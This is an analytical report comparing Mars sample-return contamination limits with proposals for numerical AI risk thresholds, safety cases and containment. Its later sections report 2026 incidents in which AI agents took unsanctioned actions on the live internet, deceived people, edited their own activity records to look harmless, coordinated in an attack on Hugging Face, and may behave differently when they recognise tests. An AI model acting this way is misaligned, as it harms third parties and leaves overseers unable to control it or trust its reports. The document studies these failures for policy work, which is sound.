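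Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that on 28 August NASA announced an outside team called M-FORCE to reassess the risk of contaminating Mars. The team was to work from September to November 2026, using more than sixty years of data on the Martian atmosphere and surface, and to check how much cleaning spacecraft before launch has helped. NASA expects to publish the team's final report.

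Blizovsky also gives figures that help test the complaint that planetary protection is expensive. In April 2026 ESA estimated that it accounted for up to about 5% of the cost of the mission that will land the Rosalind Franklin rover on Mars, and for less than 1% of the cost of an orbiter. Easing the rules would probably bring only modest savings, at least for missions like these. A sample return would be different because it also needs containment hardware and a special laboratory.

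The order could still affect returned samples in two ways. First, Isaacman asked the planetary protection officer to review NASA's requirements for all the worlds it explores and to recommend changes by December 2026. Those requirements cover both directions of travel, so the review could extend to the return rules even though the order is about the outward journey. Second, if a lander that collects samples carries more microbes from Earth, a false positive is more likely to keep harmless rock in containment. The exception for missions that search for life should prevent this if NASA counts collecting samples as a search for life.

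### Rules with an expiry date

NASA's 2021 rules for robotic missions, which include those on restricted returns, were due to expire on 24 September 2026, five days before Isaacman's order appeared. He neither mentions the expiry nor names a replacement. This probably matters less than it seems, because NASA seems to treat an expiry date as a reminder to revise a document, not as the date it stops applying. In July 2022 Seasly listed an older policy as current a month after its expiry date, and NASA had already extended that policy once, in 2013. The one-in-a-million figure is in a note in a separate technical standard.

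It would still be better for NASA to confirm which text applies. A safety officer who wants to refuse a return needs a rule that clearly applies, especially if a project manager is looking for a reason to go ahead.

A crewed mission to Mars would be the harder test of these rules, and it is Isaacman's main reason for changing them. COSPAR says that planetary protection goals should not be relaxed to accommodate people, and asks for a way to quarantine the crew during and after the mission. In its 2024 text, COSPAR admitted that astronauts on Mars, or their life-support equipment, would "inevitably" be exposed to Martian material. The 2026 version omits that sentence, but the exposure would still happen. Engineers can sterilise a metal container or send it past Earth if they suspect a leak. They can't do either to a crew, so again nobody could refuse the return at the last decision before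 entry.

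## What probability standards have been proposed or adopted for AI

Unlike the space agencies, the people who set limits for AI have so far mostly stated them in words rather than probabilities. A few scientists have proposed probabilities, but the companies that build the most advanced systems have not adopted them in their published rules.

### Demands that AI be safe before anyone builds it

The strictest demands concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement asking for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it "will be done safely and controllably". The signatories included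 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and conservative commentators such as Steve Bannon, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, described the statement as a proposal to require "adequate safety measures". Adequate measures can leave some risk, so this is a looser demand than the text's "will be done safely", which allows none if taken literally.

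The condition also depends on agreement among scientists, who could agree on the size of a risk without agreeing that it was small enough. If nearly every expert put the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000, some would call that safe and others would be appalled. A government applying the condition would have to decide which scientists count, how many must agree, and what level of risk they must agree on.

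The demand is close to the prohibitory version of the precautionary principle, which the European Science Foundation rejected for Mars because no mission could satisfy it. That objection is weaker for AI, since many of the signatories would presumably accept a very long wait.

A wider coalition repeated the demand in March 2026 in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* counts 34 principles and reports support from trade unions, faith groups and both the American left and right. The declaration's text, as given in *Say No To Reckless AI* on the campaign site Stop the Race to Replace Humans, requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "can be done safely", where the 2025 statement has "will be". A developer could meet the newer wording by showing that a safe method exists, without showing that it would use that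 method. The coalition may not have intended the change, but a regulator would have to choose between the two wordings.

The coalition also wants to ban building AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. An inspector could look for these abilities without estimating the chance of a disaster, although it would be hard to prove that a system lacked them.

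By September 2026 much of the concern was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI wrote that developers should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Three civil society groups used almost the same words in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and ask governments for a common threshold that independent experts would verify, though they do not propose a value for it. They also want an authority that could make developers demonstrate safety, even for systems used only inside the company.

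Governments have also left thresholds undefined. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of the most advanced models. They want UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). Twenty-two leaders endorsed the call at first, not including those of the United States, China, Britain or France, and nobody specified the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). A year earlier, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) urged international agreement on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026.

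Some campaigners ask for more time without setting a safety condition. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", which a government could deliver without deciding what counts as safe.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control over the future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Any way of building it would probably carry some chance of losing control, so the commitment means little until OpenAI decides how large a chance is too much. The press accounts of the proposal include no such figure.

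### Numbers that scientists have suggested

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would decline, but the passengers had already accepted a much smaller chance of a fatal crash by getting into the taxi. The example supports a risk limit well below 1% that depends on what people stand to gain, but not a limit of zero.

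In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell suggests that an acceptable chance of human extinction would be between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. He starts from the idea that people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year.

These figures look strict, but they are only 10 to 100 times tighter than the limit for a meltdown, which would do far less damage. With 8.2 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be:

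8.2 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 82 a year at the looser figure

8.2 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 8.2 a year at the stricter one

A meltdown with a one in ten million chance would have to kill between 82 million and 820 million people to match that. Britain's nuclear limit, scaled up to the whole population, came to about 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ a year, which is more than 8,000 times stricter than Russell's lower figure. Anyone who also counts the loss of future generations would want an even tighter limit.

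Russell may only have wanted to show that AI misses even a generous target. He says that today's systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". His two ranges fit together if the current risk is about one in 1,000 a year:

10⁻⁸ × 10⁵ = 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ = 10⁻³

At that rate, the total risk would take about 105 years to reach 10%. The same article reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and other industry leaders have given higher figures. If they expect the danger to come within a few decades, Russell's multiple is too small.

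Russell's limit would allow a chance of between one in ten million and one in a million that humanity ends within a century. The upper end equals Europe's limit for Mars samples, but Europe's limit is for the escape of a particle that is probably harmless.

He has also asked for something closer to ordinary safety regulation, telling NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Britain does roughly this for nuclear accidents, with a separate limit for those that kill at least 100 people. Unlike a single limit on extinction risk, a set of limits like that would also cover disasters well short of extinction.

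The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control before anyone argues about a limit. He and three of his students call this probability the "Compton constant". The term appears in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, an archived copy of a Guardian article. The name refers to Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who led the American atomic bomb project. In a 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck, Compton said he had approved the first bomb test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million. Other accounts of the interview give three in one million, which is nine times higher, and present it as a limit that Compton had chosen beforehand.

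Compton's colleagues had physical laws and measurements to work from. Tegmark still thinks the exercise is worth doing for AI, because if several companies calculated the figure in the same way, the results could create political pressure for safety rules. According to PC Gamer, he said it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". But a company could publish a 5% chance of losing control, and keep building, without going against anything he asks for in that article. He would also need the companies to agree on what they were estimating, which people who give such figures now do not:

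| Person | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 10% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 25% |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | Extinction, or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation | About one in three |
| Max Tegmark | Highly advanced AI threatens humanity | 90% |

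In press reports, none of these estimates is tied to a particular system or a stated time period. Turner called his own an intuitive assessment, not a formal model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026).

### The argument over numerical thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ask whether companies should use risk thresholds, which limit the probability and size of harm, to decide what to build and release. For example, a risk threshold could require that an AI system not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They distinguish risk thresholds from compute thresholds, which limit how much computation goes into training a system, and capability thresholds, which limit what the system can do.

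Their main argument for risk thresholds is that these thresholds address the harm people care about. A system's ability to write malicious code matters because of the damage it could cause, and the same ability can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. A risk threshold also lets a government compare the risks of AI with those of reactors or aircraft, and it commits a company to a level of risk before the company knows how its next system will perform.

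The main argument against probability standards for AI is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. Suppose a regulator limits the chance that a new system causes a catastrophe to one in a million. If one team of experts estimates the chance at one in 1,000 and another at one in ten million, the system is 1,000 times over the limit by the first estimate and ten times under it by the second. The evidence may not be good enough to show which team is right, and the company has an incentive to hire the team with the lower estimate.

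Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. In their view, regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, and could use them more directly if risk estimates improve.

NASA turned Viking's probability limit into a baking time and temperature, using decades of research on heat and microbes to connect them to the probability. AI developers can test for capabilities, but they have much less evidence connecting a test score to the chance of a catastrophe. Capability thresholds make day-to-day decisions easier but don't remove that uncertainty, because experts still have to guess where to set them.

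Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more hostile, though it criticizes estimates of catastrophe in general. Its two writers say they have no special expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of disaster. They think people should examine the actual pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" figures. In their experience, supposedly new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the remedies are less drastic than either side expects.

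This is a good reason to distrust the percentages in the table, but a weaker reason to reject limits. A regulator could set a limit for each pathway, such as an attack on a power grid, and estimate that risk from more evidence than anyone has about extinction. Doubts about an estimate don't show that the true risk is lower. The writers accept that AI can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware.

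### Limits on how capable a system may become

The newest proposals from the companies mostly avoid the problem by limiting capability directly. Altman and Brockman want an industry-wide limit on how far AI can surpass people, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. Before a system passed each set level of capability, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would measure capability partly by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

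Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability, p, to each piece that actually comes next. Over N pieces:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

If the model gave every correct piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

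A company can calculate perplexity exactly, but scores depend on the test passage and on how a model divides text into pieces, which makes it hard to compare companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such comparisons are difficult and that perplexity misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its own scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

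At the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show that they can still monitor what a model is doing, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. This test is more concrete than "safely", but it does not set a limit on risk, since someone would still have to decide how much unsafe behaviour the monitors may miss. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

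Hours earlier on the same day, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it waited 14 days, but Anthropic would presumably have to estimate from experience whether that is long enough to find a serious fault. Amodei also wants a law requiring risk assessments, independent tests and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

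### What companies have to do now

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to making companies state what risk they accept. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must write down their own criteria for accepting a "systemic" risk, usually as tiers of measurable capability, and allow a margin for error. The tiers may include probability estimates, but the code sets no common maximum, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different risks.

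The companies' own frameworks follow a similar pattern. Anthropic published the first prominent one in 2023 and organised it around levels of capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for its models' abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't put a probability on it. Models at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and models at the Critical level must also have them during development.

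OpenAI decides what counts as "sufficiently". It can still refuse a release on that basis, and in 2026 it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But without a number, outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to the next one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is now revising the framework.

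In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI also proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power.

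The guidelines cover the training of a model and not its later use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For example, they tell developers to keep records that nobody can alter, and to monitor agents live so that a dangerous run pauses automatically. They also tell developers to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested and to set a level at which they would stop, which is a kind of numerical limit on a warning sign.

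OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before public release. The reviews are a little like the decisions at each stage of a Mars return, but reviewers judge whether the protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access, without a numerical standard equivalent to one in a million.

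Outside checks have begun under a voluntary White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, according to the Associated Press. The companies agreed to internal controls and independent assessment, but the agreement cannot be enforced in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the evaluators OpenAI has let in: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. These evaluators can find a broken safeguard and, in some cases, publish what they find. OpenAI still decides whether the remaining risk is too high, since neither its framework nor the reported terms of the accord set a risk limit against which the evaluators could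 judge it.

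## Whether a release limit could be written for AI

Europe's limit for Mars samples fits in one sentence, so it is easy to try out on AI. With the Mars details removed, the sentence has four blanks:

> The probability that [event] involving [anything above a threshold] shall be at most [number] for [period].

A first attempt at filling them in might be:

> The probability that an AI system above capability level C acts outside its permitted limits shall be at most one in a million for 100 years after its training begins.

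This wording sets a required result and leaves the method to the developer, as the Mars rules do. ECSS defines its requirements by what a project must accomplish, and COSPAR lets the mission's engineers choose the most cost-effective means. An AI developer could use any mix of barriers, monitoring and training methods that met the limit. Whether the limit would protect anyone depends on how the blanks are filled in.

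### An event that every catastrophe must pass through

Martian material can damage Earth's environment only after it escapes, so a limit on escapes also limits the chance of damage. An AI clause needs an event with the same property. These are the obvious candidates:

| Event | What an inspector could check | A catastrophe that would bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Whether the training took place | None caused by that model |
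| Use inside the company | The company's own records | Harm during testing, or by someone who stole the model |
| Theft of the model | Whether a copy left, if anyone noticed | Harm through the company's own systems or its public service |
| The system acting outside its limits | Logs of what the system did | A permitted user gets help with an attack |
| Public deployment | The release date | Harm during training, testing or internal use |

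Training is the only step that comes before every catastrophe a model could cause. But training is a decision, not an accident. If a company decides to train a model, the probability that training happens is close to one, so limiting it to one in a million would amount to a ban. The Mars equivalent is leaving the samples on Mars. Internal use and public deployment are also decisions.

A clause about public deployment would also miss anything that happened before deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has part of this gap, because it covers externally deployed models but covers internal ones only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight.

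Theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, looks most like the escape of a particle. The weights are files, and a thief who copies them once can copy them again, much as an escaped microbe can multiply. But someone could also do great harm with a model whose weights never left the company, by using it through the company's website. And some developers release their weights deliberately, for anyone to download.

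The draft clause uses the fourth event, a system acting outside its limits. This event covers the fear that people will lose control of AI, but whether it has occurred depends on how the limits were defined. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran into this problem in July 2026 while testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on a cyber security exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. However, AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* confirms that none broke out of the sandbox, the isolated environment where they ran.

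The score would be 0 out of 122 if the clause counted escapes from the sandbox, and 10 out of 122 if it counted actions beyond the scope of the test. Someone could even argue that the agents broke no rule, since nobody had specifically told them not to use the internet in this way, whereas a grain of dust is either inside or outside its container regardless of what anyone wrote down beforehand.

The trouble with choosing one event shows up in the arithmetic. If R is the event that the clause limits and h is the harm given release, the full formula is:

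P(damage) = P(R) × h + P(damage without R)

The last term is zero for a Mars mission, because samples that stay sealed can't hurt anyone outside, but it may be the largest term for AI. If a company cut the chance of theft to one in a million but the chance of a catastrophe through ordinary use was one in 1,000, the total would still be about one in 1,000.

Another option is to count every output of the system, including messages, files and actions, since any catastrophe would have to come through one of them. But a system in use produces output all day, so the probability of a "release" would be one. A workable limit would have to separate harmful output from harmless output. The Mars rule avoids that judgement by counting the release of even a sterile grain of basalt as a failure.

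### A counterpart to particle size

The Mars threshold works because particle size is easy to measure, barriers can block particles by size, and the limit has a biological basis.

Training computation is also easy to measure, and a company knows it before the model exists. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year. Tests of ability are closer to what matters but harder to treat as measurements.

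AISI uses "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must find weaknesses in a target system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A model called Mythos Preview later succeeded 73% of the time. A threshold of "can solve some expert exercises" would have covered no models at first and the leading ones soon afterwards.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per run on its easier exercises and up to 50 million on the harder ones. A model that failed with the smaller budget might succeed with the larger. For the harder exercises, each score is an average of five runs. If a model has a one in five chance of solving a particular task, the chance that it fails five times in a row is:

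0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

So testers who relied on five runs of that task would conclude about a third of the time that the model couldn't do it. They can make this error less likely by running more tests, and a cautious rule could count doubtful models as over the threshold. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. This resembles the advice to put Mars samples in the most dangerous group of pathogens before anyone has examined them.

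Even a cautious threshold wouldn't ensure that AI systems below it were safe, because several of them might together do something that none could do alone. A particle below 0.01 micrometres is too small to carry a known virus, and two such particles don't join up to make one that can. In AISI's exercise, by contrast, one agent left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. A threshold would therefore have to apply to the whole arrangement of models, tools and network access, and testers would have to examine a new arrangement each time a company connected its model to something else.

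### What the incidents of 2026 mean for the number

AISI's exercise is unusual because it gives a count of failures and also a count of attempts. Seven models took part, and 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in the 10 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that the other nine runs were all Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
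|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall rate, 8.2%, is about 82,000 times one in a million. The five other models had no failures, but 44 runs are too few to tell us much about rare events. By the 3/n rule, they only suggest that the true rate is below about 7%.

None of these figures is a rate for AI in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour, to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. Hard or impossible tasks probably make a model more likely to break rules, although some agents broke them even with correct instructions. The runs were also not independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind.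 AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

If the chance of an unsanctioned action had been one in a million per run under the test conditions, the chance of seeing even one in 122 runs would have been about one in 8,200. A one-in-a-million claim is therefore almost certainly false for this configuration. It could be true for ordinary use, but whoever makes it has to show which differences from the test conditions account for a factor of 82,000.

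Suppose filters cut the rate by a factor of 100, controls on internet access by another 100, and clearer instructions by 10. If these effects were independent, the rate would be:

0.082 ÷ (100 × 100 × 10) = 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ per run

That is just inside one in a million per run. But a Mars mission happens once, and companies run agents all the time. At a million runs a year, that rate would produce 0.82 unsanctioned actions a year on average, and the chance of at least one in a year would be about 56%. To hold the chance for the whole year to one in a million, the rate per run would have to be:

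10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁻¹²

The draft clause sets a period of 100 years, which would be stricter still. A long period makes some sense for theft, because a stolen copy lasts as long as somebody keeps it. A limit per year or per run would be easier to apply to the behaviour of a system in use, provided the clause specified which one applied.

There is no usable count of attempts for the companies' own incidents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, and that the company then tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run of that kind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged messages, and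 that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports a similar disclosure by Anthropic, which blamed misconfigured tests.

The agents were in contact and influenced one another, so 700 out of 1,200 should not be read as a failure rate of 58%. Under a rule written like the Mars limit, the whole episode would count as one failure, and a single agent getting out would have been enough to cause it. Engineers would call the agents' communication a common cause. Because of it, adding up the risks of separate agents could badly misjudge the chance that many fail together.

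These episodes also suggest that a risk analysis for AI agents may be more likely to be wrong. AISI had judged internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. An analysis written in June 2026 could have left out the behaviour seen in July. The earlier Mars illustration used a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the analysis. A figure that low would be hard to defend for AI agents, since AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed failures of this kind that summer.

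### Contents that can respond to their container

The rocks inside a sample container will behave the same way however many times engineers drop it. The seal may wear out, but the rocks won't look for its weakest point, whereas an AI agent with a difficult goal may do something close to that. AISI found that its agents kept searching for a way through, sometimes by trying to deceive people. When someone publicly challenged one agent's work, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

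An AI agent that alters its own logs makes monitoring less reliable, and monitoring is a kind of evidence that a Mars team could rely on. Engineers can prevent much of this by keeping the logs where the agent can't reach them.

The other is testing, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises a test with probability t and then behaves well, and otherwise breaks the rules at a rate m. Testers would measure:

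observed rate = (1 − t) × m

If the model recognised 99% of tests, the observed rate would be a hundredth of the rate in real use. The observed rate could also be too high, because an agent that took its surroundings for a fictional exercise might do things that it wouldn't do to real people. AISI hasn't established when its agents understood that their actions were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. So nobody knows whether its 8% is higher or lower than the rate would be if the same agents believed the setting was real.

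Software can at least be tested faster than spacecraft. The three million failure-free trials needed to support a one-in-a-million rate would take thousands of years with capsules. If an automated attack on a software barrier takes a minute, 1,000 machines could run three million attacks in about two days. But such attacks test only the methods that somebody has thought of. Testing the agents themselves takes much longer because they work over many steps. If each run took a day, the same machines would need about eight years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

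AISI concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". If a barrier holds even when the model is trying to get out, engineers can leave the model's intentions out of the calculation, as Mars engineers leave out biology. They still need to know how capable the model is, because a barrier that stops one model may not stop a more capable one.

### What a safety case for AI can show

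If nobody can verify the probability directly, a developer can make a safety case, as the engineers planning the Mars return did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York (2026), traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. The paper compares that tradition with the safety cases that AI researchers have been drafting since 2024, and finds the newer ones thin.

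Some of these drafts argue that a system can't do the harmful thing (inability). Others argue that safeguards would hold even if the system tried to defeat them (control). The Mars equivalents would be showing that the samples are sterile and that the container is sound, respectively. An inability argument gets weaker as models improve. AISI's result on expert exercises already makes it hard to argue that the best models can't attack computer systems, so a case for those models would need to rely on control.

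Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases, which tend to concentrate on the decision to deploy a model and to rely on testers not having found a problem. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the evidence. They want a case that starts before training and continues until the developer retires the system. It would cover questions such as which training methods to use and whether a new design would make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow.

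That fits the incidents of 2026, which happened in testing, before any decision to deploy. A safety case that began at deployment would not have covered them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks writing safety cases harms people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They share his worry about what engineers call "paper safety", in which a team writes a document to justify a decision it has already made.

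The reply works for a team that wants to find its own mistakes, but it doesn't show what would happen at a company with a launch date and a competitor. One proposal is to have someone other than the developer write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, which reviewers would read beside the developer's document. Feakins and colleagues are unimpressed because British defence authorities have considered risk cases and rejected them, and because the idea began as a replacement for safety cases. That history doesn't settle the matter for AI. Defence reviewers usually know the kind of system they are reviewing, while AI reviewers may need someone whose job is to look for what the developer missed.

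They also object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because the method depends on engineers adapting the argument to the system. A numerical limit is compatible with that flexibility, since Europe's Mars standard sets the number but doesn't prescribe the argument for meeting it. In a good AI safety case, a developer could show that particular barriers stopped particular attacks, that independent teams had tried to break them, and that it had a tested way to shut the system down. It couldn't show that the chance of failure was one in a million, because the evidence for that doesn't exist.

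### The cost of keeping AI contained

Mars samples would keep most of their value inside a sealed laboratory, but most of an AI system's value comes from contact with the world. An assistant that can't send an answer is useless to a customer, and an agent that manages someone's accounts must have access to them. A few uses would suit containment, such as searching for a mathematical proof that people then check, but most of the products that bring in the industry's revenue would not.

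Containment also makes it harder to learn how dangerous a system is. AISI turned on internet access to learn what a capable attacker could achieve with these models. Its reforms include finer network controls, which it hopes will keep the tests realistic. If a tighter boundary hides a dangerous ability, people can wrongly conclude from the test that the system is safe. Mars scientists have a milder version of this problem, because some tests would use up the samples.

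This difference would change how people applied best available technique, which allows for cost. For a Mars mission, a second containment vessel adds mass and expense but leaves the samples intact. For an AI company, cutting a system off from the internet may remove the reason for selling it. Regulators could still call that cost reasonable if they thought the danger was great enough, but they would have to weigh it against an estimate of harm, and the Mars approach was designed to avoid needing one.

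### One limit and many developers

A limit on a single mission comes close to a limit on the total risk, because so few missions are likely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies at leading AI companies, and each company releases a series of models. If twelve companies each developed ten models a year, and every model just met a limit of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about:

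12 × 10 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴

Over a century at that pace, the risk would be about 1.2%. A regulator who wanted to limit the whole industry's risk to one in a million would have to divide that allowance among the companies and decide how much to reserve for newcomers.

If a thirteenth developer ignored the limit and ran a risk of one in 100 a year, it would contribute about 80 times as much risk as the other twelve together. Tightening the limit for the twelve would then hardly change the total.

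Planetary protection has an international forum, COSPAR's panel, that can at least agree on common guidelines. COSPAR describes the panel as the only international mechanism set up in response to Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. About half its members represent the authorities responsible for complying with the treaty, and the rest are independent scientists. The chair and vice-chairs may not represent any such authority. AI has no comparable treaty. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced that OpenAI would push for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States based on capability. COSPAR can't bind any space agency, whereas a national law could bind several of the leading AI companies at once, though not their foreign competitors.

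### The case for copying the method

The Mars rules show that regulators can set a limit without first estimating harm. John Rummel, who drafted the original one-in-a-million requirement, still says that people don't know enough about Mars to quantify the danger of contagion, according to Scientific American. His requirement limited the chance of a release, which engineers could work with. Similarly, people who disagree about whether AI could end civilisation might still agree that an unreleased model shouldn't contact strangers.

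The rules also require Mars samples to be treated as dangerous until someone shows they are safe, and the 2025 reviewers whose work Stoll presented kept this approach. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to keep a new model contained until it had shown the model was safe, and an inconclusive test would count against release.

Approval in stages, which NASA and ESA planned for the Mars return, would also work well for AI. A developer could seek approval before a large training run, before its own staff used the model, and before the public did. OpenAI already holds internal reviews at the last two points. Independent approval would put the burden of proof on the developer while stopping was still easy. After a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model by deleting it.

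A numerical limit would be useful even if nobody could meet it. Rummel chose one in a million partly to expose problems of design and cost. If AISI had been working to such a target in July 2026, it would have had to explain how it could meet the target while running tests with open internet access and no live monitoring. That might have led it to change the arrangement before the incident.

### The case against

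The Mars limit protects people because a sample can't harm anyone while it stays sealed. Preventing any one of the AI events would not rule out catastrophe in the same way. A company could meet a strict limit on theft or sandbox escapes while its public product helped someone commit mass murder. The limit would then be worse than useless if it led officials to believe they had dealt with the danger.

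If nobody can check the estimated risk, a developer could also meet the limit on paper without making its system safer. An engineer who reports a one in a million chance of a broken seal can at least cite the materials, the loads and the record of similar parts. An AI developer who reported the same figure would be relying on guesses about a system that behaves differently from its predecessor. Companies with an incentive to release would find experts whose guesses were low enough to meet the limit.

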